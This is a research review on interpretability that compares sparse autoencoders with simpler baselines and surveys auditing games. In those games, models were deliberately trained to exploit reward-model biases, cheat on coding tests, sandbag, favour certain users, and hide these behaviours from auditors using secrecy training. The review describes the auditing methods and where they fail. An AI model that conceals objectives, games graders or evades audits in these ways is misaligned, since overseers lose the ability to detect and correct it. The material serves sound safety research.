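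Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their comparison does not establish this, because the oracle method also used a different training objective from its rivals, and they did not test it on an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues had included that control, and the apparent benefit of the right location disappeared. Combining this control with the attack from *LACUNA* would show whether location affects how easily the facts can be recovered. The low scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex may also be weak evidence about ordinary facts, since nothing would lead a model to store those in randomly scattered weights.

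Two other papers are more favourable to localisation. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but ablating them removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial attacks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with tests on the weights to find MLP layers in models that process both images and text. It reports that these layers were important for making a model forget one person without forgetting others.

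Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits based on it were often no better than updating the whole model. Their explanation is that tracing favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so an edit there can block one way of expressing the fact while leaving the fact in the model. They predicted that edits to the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up would last better.

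To find those layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes to detect each athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would name a different sport for some athletes. When they asked about the sport in a multiple-choice question instead of the original sentence, these edits beat those in other locations by more than 40% in accuracy. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

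Guo and colleagues also compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP blocks, so the advantage does not come just from editing MLPs. This is the kind of evidence that Casper asked for. The method still takes a lot of manual analysis, and its benefit varied. On CounterFact, the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing no matter where the edit was made. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most choices of layer worked about equally well.

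## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Nanda replied to Casper in 2023 that superposition stood in the way of useful tools, and researchers hoped that SAEs would remove that obstacle. An SAE would split polysemantic neurons into features that each mean one thing, so people could read a model's activations as a short list of concepts. They could then trace circuits from concept to concept, or watch for a dangerous concept and switch it off. Researchers put so much work into SAEs over the next two years that the methods' record on practical tasks is a good test of Nanda's answer.

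Progress looked fast at first. Anthropic's 2023 work used a single-layer transformer. By May 2024 the company had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and reported features that responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. It also released a demonstration in which strengthening one feature made Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that superposition would have topped a list of the field's open problems a year earlier, and then discussed the five problems he saw as next.

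### Casper's forecast

On 5 May 2024, shortly before the Claude 3 Sonnet results came out, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He was almost certain that it would show examples for readers to judge by eye (99%) and edit the model in ways that happened to be easy (95%). He also expected a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task (80%). He gave the other seven predictions probabilities of 5% to 25%. They included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour (25%), fine-tuning a model through its SAE features better than methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (20%), flagging abnormal inputs (15%) and making arbitrary edits (5%).

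In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that the paper had done the first three things and none of the others. For each thing to which he had assigned probability p, he added 1 − p points if the paper did it and subtracted p points if it did not. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. But the score is only weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. It equals the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74, and if the seven unlikely things were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of them would happen.

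His other objection, which does not depend on the score, was that Anthropic had chosen which edits to show and had made hardly any comparison with other ways of making them. Casper wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of edits, such as those of Meng and colleagues, and see whether an SAE could make them. He also wondered whether the research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. One commenter replied that it was valuable to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that outsiders could not have run that experiment. Another had looked at a feature for dangerous AI and found that some texts clearly about the subject activated it only weakly, which would make it hard to use as an alarm.

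Casper did not think SAEs were a dead end. In October 2024, a prediction market that Nanda had set up gave a 63% chance that they would beat baselines at a practical task within a year. Casper thought this was too low.

### What reconstruction error and sparsity miss

Researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations and by L0, the number of dictionary items they used at a time. An SAE counted as better than another if it rebuilt activations more accurately at the same L0. Researchers used these measures because they were easy to compute and because nobody had a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. But neither measure shows whether an SAE has kept the information somebody needs.

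Suppose one direction in activation space varies between −10 and 10 with the topic of a text, and another varies between −1 and 1 depending on whether a request is harmful. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variation, and it needs one dictionary item instead of two. It would score very well on both reconstruction and sparsity, but nobody could use it to detect harmful requests.

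The sparsity penalty can also distort features. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is the word *snake*" as (0, 1), so its activations for *snake* are (1, 1). Rebuilding them from these two directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. Using a single direction halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71), reduces the penalty to 1.41λ, so training favours a *snake* feature that also covers the first letter. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on *snake*, which misleads anyone who relies on it. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known failures of SAEs, along with features that never activate, duplicated features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random weights.

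Average scores for feature labels don't solve the problem. Random networks can score well on them, and so could an SAE that relies on features nobody can explain. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, imagine an SAE that rebuilds N-dimensional activations and has a dictionary of far more than N features. N of the features do the rebuilding but don't mean anything, and each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. Nearly every label would be accurate, so the average would be high. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

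### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported how well SAEs could detect harmful user requests to a chatbot, a task outside interpretability itself. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be competitive at something. The standard method is to train a linear probe on labelled examples, using all of a layer's activations. The SAE probes had the same labelled examples but could use only a few dictionary items, sometimes just one. The team expected this limit to help with unfamiliar requests, because a probe with few inputs is less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

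The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a role) to some of the harmful requests. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

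The linear probe scored 1.0, the maximum, on the familiar kind of prompt and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar kind. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. SAE probes with around 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection, and had not been trained on real chats. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap.

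The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAEs instead of the originals, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. In pairs of unfamiliar prompts, the probe trained on rebuilt activations ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the probe trained on the originals.

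Smith and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. The SAE may lack some of the directions it needs, or have learned them badly. It may also represent misleading patterns just as clearly as relevant ones, in which case using few features would not protect against the misleading ones. By the end, the team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe here.

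An advantage would have been hard to show on this task, since no method can noticeably beat 0.999. The result shows that a linear probe, which takes little compute, was enough here, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where linear probes perform poorly. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts. Without this cleaning, the probe might have learned those differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

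### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely for conditions that would favour SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines, which could use the whole activation vector, were logistic regression (a common kind of linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

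A new method will beat the old ones on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the existing methods. The practitioner tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on a validation set, and then measures its score on separate test data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.90 in validation and the best existing method scores 0.89, but on the test data the SAE probe scores 0.86 and the existing method would have scored 0.88. Adding the SAE probe has then lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.02.

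With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAEs with a lower L0 made worse probes, although a low L0 was one of their designers' goals.

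On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the English phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could learn which tokens to use, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's own baseline had used every token,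 but it took the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly because a single raw activation usually doesn't represent anything in particular.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels say this happened repeatedly. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, but promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a good baseline. Gallifant and colleagues also reported an advantage for SAE classifiers in 2025, again over baselines that used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters but warns against using it to explain the whole disagreement. Testing that explanation would require comparing the methods with the same model, data, classifier and way of choosing features.

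### Detecting and steering with 500 concepts

AxBench tested whether SAEs could also change what a model writes. Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so an SAE feature supposedly represented each concept.

For most of the other methods, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, to write texts containing the concept. The full training set had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. At under $0.00006 per example, the set for each concept cost less than a cent. The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

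To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer about baseball scores zero if it ignores the user's instruction. The researchers could tune the strength of each steering method on some instructions before testing it on others.

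| Method | What it could use for each concept | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the concept and a language model to write the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | The 72 texts with the concept | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | All 144 examples | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | All 144 examples | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | All 144 examples | 0.94 | 0.10 |
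| Word counts | All 144 examples | 0.91 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | The label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen by testing | All 144 examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the 144 examples to choose a feature, instead of relying on its label, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.92. They acknowledge that the automatically written labels often described particular words and missed broader ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors, including a feature that detected references to Italy almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". However, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, did about as well as the better-chosen features, so detection was probably an easy test.

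In AxBench, choosing SAE features by testing them did not improve steering. The linear probe's direction was among the best for detection but steered worse than the SAE's. Difference-in-means steered better than the SAE, but prompting steered far better than both. These results count against most steering vectors, not only those from SAEs. The best direction came from ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues invented that trains a single direction to detect and steer at the same time.

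### Finding what nobody had looked for

In these tests, researchers named a concept and measured how well an SAE could detect or produce it. SAEs were more useful when nobody had yet named the concept. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

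Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature marked many supposedly grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, and it was often right. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. Another dataset was meant to test whether a probe could tell ChatGPT's writing from a person's, but a feature for punctuation scored 0.82 on it because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

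Simpler methods could also find both problems. Logistic regression picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation. But they had already found both problems with SAEs, and it is easier to find a problem with another method when you know what to look for. A fairer test would give the two methods to people who didn't know about the problems and compare how many they found in the same time.

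*Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods for acting on known concepts, but argues that they are still worth using to discover unknown ones. For example, a researcher could use them to look for concepts that predict whether people will read a headline, or for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's decisions. Social scientists have taken up the idea, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cites several studies that use SAEs to generate hypotheses about collections of text.

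This is a good answer to the probing studies, but it makes SAEs useful for something other than their original purpose. Smith and colleagues point out that their discoveries were about datasets as much as models. Someone could use an SAE trained on a small open model to clean the data for a much larger one, without learning anything about how the larger one works. Discovery also needs its own baselines, such as having a language model read the texts and suggest patterns.

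### Why DeepMind moved on

Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but say it would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also considered work by Kantamneni and colleagues, by Wu and colleagues, and by Farrell and colleagues, the last of whom had found SAEs less effective than baselines at making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the SAE successes with clear comparisons were narrow. In one, Karvonen and colleagues had used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns used in programming). Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat other methods.

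DeepMind's team therefore made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. This was part of a wider change of agenda, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out in December 2025. The team still expected SAEs to help people explore puzzling behaviour, and saw some promise in using them to audit models. It advised SAE researchers to focus on known flaws such as feature absorption and to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

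### Would better SAEs change the results?

All three 2025 studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so its flaws could have affected all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating their main experiments on Llama 3.1 with a different collection of SAEs. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity improved over the same period, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

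*Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats the available alternatives on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. But on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the design again brought only a marginal improvement. Small improvements are even harder to interpret because, in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE with random directions detected concepts nearly as well as a trained one.

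There has been more progress on steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features works better than using one, which makes sense if an SAE has split a concept between several dictionary items. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will steer. This could help with the problem on AxBench, where features that were good at detection were not especially good at steering.

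*Steering LLMs?*, the partial rebuttal of AxBench, addressed the bad labels. It took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag but not in other posts. It then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. The SAE was nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but prompting still scored higher overall.

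The comparison with LoRA is unfair because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. The 50 matches were also the best from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, whereas LoRA was tested on whatever concepts were on the list. The experiment does show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE features can do. Showing that they match fine-tuning would require fine-tuning the model on the new concepts too.

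*Steering LLMs?* also suggests that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. For anyone choosing a tool, that training is a reason to use prompting. The objection is stronger when the purpose is to test an explanation, because steering can show that a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests. Steering might also work where prompting fails, for instance when a user persuades a model to ignore its instructions, but AxBench used ordinary requests and did not test this. *Steering LLMs?* calls steering "controlled damage" to the model and says it is less suitable for commercial use.

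### Alternatives to the dictionary

The case for SAEs assumes that neurons are tangled and need separating. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this assumption was mostly wrong. Cammarata re-examined an image classifier known for a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata blames the old design and weak tools for most of the confusion, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in very large language models too.

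If this is right, the field spent years building a tool for a problem that better-designed networks hardly have. That would fit the results of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where SAE features generally did no better than ordinary neurons. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. And given the BERT experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues, a high proportion of interpretable neurons is convincing only if random directions are interpretable much less often.

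Anthropic has also moved away from dictionaries as its main project, although its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still included a new kind of SAE. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed mainly to break models down into interpretable components, but over the previous year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

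One of the team's newer tools keeps the autoencoder but replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Like an SAE, the system needs no labelled concepts, so it can describe things that nobody has asked about. Its output can also be read without a separate step for labelling features.

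The training again rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a true explanation. The two models could develop descriptions that work for reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check individual cases. They also tested the tool on a complete task, where AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

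## Auditing games: can researchers find a hidden objective?

Other Anthropic researchers had built that misaligned model for a contest in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained it to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three teams succeeded, two of them using SAEs.

This was the strongest early evidence against the claim that the field was unproductive. The contest tested the field's largest promise for safety, and the teams could not choose an easy measure of success because they either found the objective or didn't. The task also suited SAEs, which had worked best when researchers didn't know in advance which concept to look for.

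### A model that plays to its grader

Developers usually train chat models with the help of a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model trained to score well can learn to exploit them, with flattery of users as one known result. Marks and colleagues turned Claude 3.5 Haiku into an extreme case, a model that did whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users would not want it.

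Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to ones that could hurt someone, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases in conversation and to hide why. It also acted on the other five, without any training to do so, which suggests it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just 47 separate habits.

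One of the invented biases described in the documents was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behaviour. Revealing the objective would therefore have gone against it, which helped keep it secret.

### Who found it, and how

| Team | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | SAEs | Both quickly found features related to reward model bias, and from there the objective |
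| One team | The training data and unrestricted sampling, but no SAEs | Found the objective by starting the model's reply for it |
| One team | Ordinary access, as a paying developer would have | Did not find the objective |

The team without SAEs wrote the opening of a private note, in the model's voice, about how to answer and what to leave out. The model then completed the note. This technique, called prefilling, requires no knowledge of a model's internals.

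Three of the four teams won, which is impressive but only weak evidence that SAEs helped. If SAEs had made no difference and the losing team had been random, there would still have been a 50% chance that both teams with SAEs won. Besides lacking SAEs, the losing team had no training data and could use the model only as an ordinary user would.

Afterwards, researchers who knew the answer compared eight techniques. Analysing the training data and analysing SAE features worked best, although keyword searches of the data required knowing what to search for. Two methods that used only the model's outputs also showed promise. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it continues a third-person description of an assistant that behaves oddly. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found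 that these methods revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Even the lower rate could be enough when sampling takes little compute, because 100 samples would give about a 70% chance of at least one hit, though somebody would still have to recognise it among the misses.

The SAEs had an advantage that an auditor might not have in practice, because Marks and colleagues had trained them on data that included the synthetic documents. The SAEs may therefore have learned a feature for "reward model bias" partly because the documents discussed it at length. This makes it hard to tell how much the auditors' success depended on the model's internals and how much on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later wrote that success at the task in earlier work had "crucially relied on training data access".

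### Casper's reassessment

In October 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research for safety into five tiers of rigour. In the lowest, researchers just assert that an explanation is right, and in the second they confirm a simple prediction. In the third, they do useful kinds of task in toy or hand-picked settings. A tool reaches the fourth if it does something useful at least as well as other methods can, and the fifth if it also does more for safety than for capabilities. Casper thought the field had barely entered the fourth tier, with the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted, and that nothing had reached the fifth. Unless something did, he wrote, the research would have been at best a big waste from the standpoint of safety.

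On 17 March 2025, Casper published a new post in his sequence, titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. He had spent two years complaining that the tools were not useful, so the title is a real concession, although "proof of concept" is a modest phrase.

His modest assessment seems right by his own scale. The game was a realistic kind of task, and the blinded teams could not pick a convenient example, so it ranks above most third-tier work. But the fourth tier requires a fair comparison with other methods, and a team without SAEs also found the objective. Auditing could more plausibly reach the fifth tier than most uses of interpretability, because a tool that exposes concealed aims is more obviously useful for checking a model than for making it more capable.

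DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority in the same month, but its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the things SAEs are good for. The paper describes the game as a test of whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model.

### The same game with AI agents

Human teams are scarce, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. This result led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to worry that an SAE may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

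A developer who has the documents can also search them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version of the audit in 2026, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data. They mostly searched there, seemingly because they assumed that misalignment comes from the later stages.

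The more interesting condition is the one without any training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), their tool for describing activations in words, on general text only. The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the 2025 game. To win, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited known reward model biases. The SAE did not help. It had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for what connected them. Agents could win with the NLA. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, and found one that described this as a known reward model bias.

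The activations that the NLA read seem to have shaped its output. An NLA starts out as a copy of the model under audit, so this one already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper, and its output could have come mostly from that knowledge. However, NLAs trained on a later layer started with the same knowledge and often mentioned particular biases, but never connected them to reward models.

The scoring also gives some reason for caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that the language model grading earlier audits had given too little credit for evidence from internals, so they adjusted its instructions until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, then kept the instructions fixed. This is a sensible procedure, but the win rates depend on their view of what counts as finding the cause. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, and did not significantly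 increase the number of habits they found.

The replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues was slightly more encouraging for ordinary SAEs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same documents and then trained it intensively to withstand questioning. The two indirect sampling methods had worked at least occasionally on the original model, but each failed in all 100 attempts on this one. However, an SAE that had not been trained on the documents had a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population unnecessarily or recommending a film. The same feature also became active on the documents about the Oxford paper.

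Before this training, the feature had mostly responded to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who read its label might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they say they cannot tell whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

All of these experiments used the same hidden objective, so they could not show whether the tools work on other objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases.

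The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to hide it. The milder version of this training gave the models examples of answers that kept the behaviour hidden. The stronger version also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

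The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in twelve of the thirteen set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of investigation it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts at every model in each set-up, which came to 896 attempts per set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
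|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. The helper model writes a varied set of inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The top three tools were all black-box, but they ranked that high only because of the helper. The same tools did not help an agent that had to use them without it.

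There were five white-box tools: SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, the logit lens (which shows the words that a middle layer is already leaning towards) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Secrecy training | Change in success rate from a white-box tool |
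|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools made almost no difference, in large part because honesty steering lowered performance in every group. Judging by the figures, the other four tools averaged about 3 points above ordinary chat, while the helper model added at least 16 points to each black-box tool. Anthropic concludes in a summary of the benchmark that white-box tools can help, but mainly on easier targets.

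The black-box tools' advantage was also limited. Text completion with the helper found over 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, unsurprisingly, since those models had learned the behaviour from plain text and the tool has them produce plain text. Its overall score implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained with conversations. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

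The comparison may also be unfair to the white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles read activations from 50 generic investigation prompts, while the helper model wrote varied inputs and could follow hints from the agent. Favouritism towards Anthropic's staff is unlikely to appear in a model's activations if nobody in the conversation works there. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour, but when the helper had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with milder secrecy training. Running an SAE on the helper's prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the inputs.

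*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained models to keep a secret and tested whether an auditor could guess it from their answers, with or without information from their activations. This information consistently helped, and lists of words read from the activations helped more than descriptions of SAE features. But when the prompts asked directly for the secret, prefilling worked better than any white-box method. The model could refuse such a question without using the secret, which left nothing in its activations to find.

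### Evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools in *AuditBench* produced the right evidence but still did not help the agents using them, a problem Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests.

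Agents sometimes ignored their tool, and in two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without the helper, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these. An agent that read Petri's reports questioned the model directly only about a third as often as an agent without them, and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

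Tools that examine a model's internals also had clear successes. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, agents using ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With the SAE they succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government gave them ideas about what to ask. With activation oracles they succeeded in 14. Two black-box tools with the helper reached 15, so access to the internals was useful but not necessary.

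It is unclear how much this should count against inner interpretability. A person who saw the SAE's feature for programming problems might have guessed the answer, and the human teams in 2025 did work out the objective from features. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a tool that only helps an expert does not meet Casper's demand for automation, and in the benchmark, raw white-box output was too long and noisy for agents to use without several stages of filtering.

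The filtering may even have contributed to the poor results on harder models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that all had the milder secrecy training.

### Auditors who know there is something to find

The teams in 2025 knew that the model had a hidden objective, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking. *AuditBench* has the same weakness to a greater degree, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate those guesses, and the false confessions of a model steered towards honesty would look like discoveries.

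*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) reports auditing games with image classifiers and language models. In the language model games, auditing methods worked only when the auditors had some hint about the undesired behaviour. Once they had one, standard methods were enough to expose it.

Taylor and colleagues included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which ones did. According to a post on the paper by Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers, the second team classified one model correctly using black-box methods and probes for deception, and two once it was also allowed to fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

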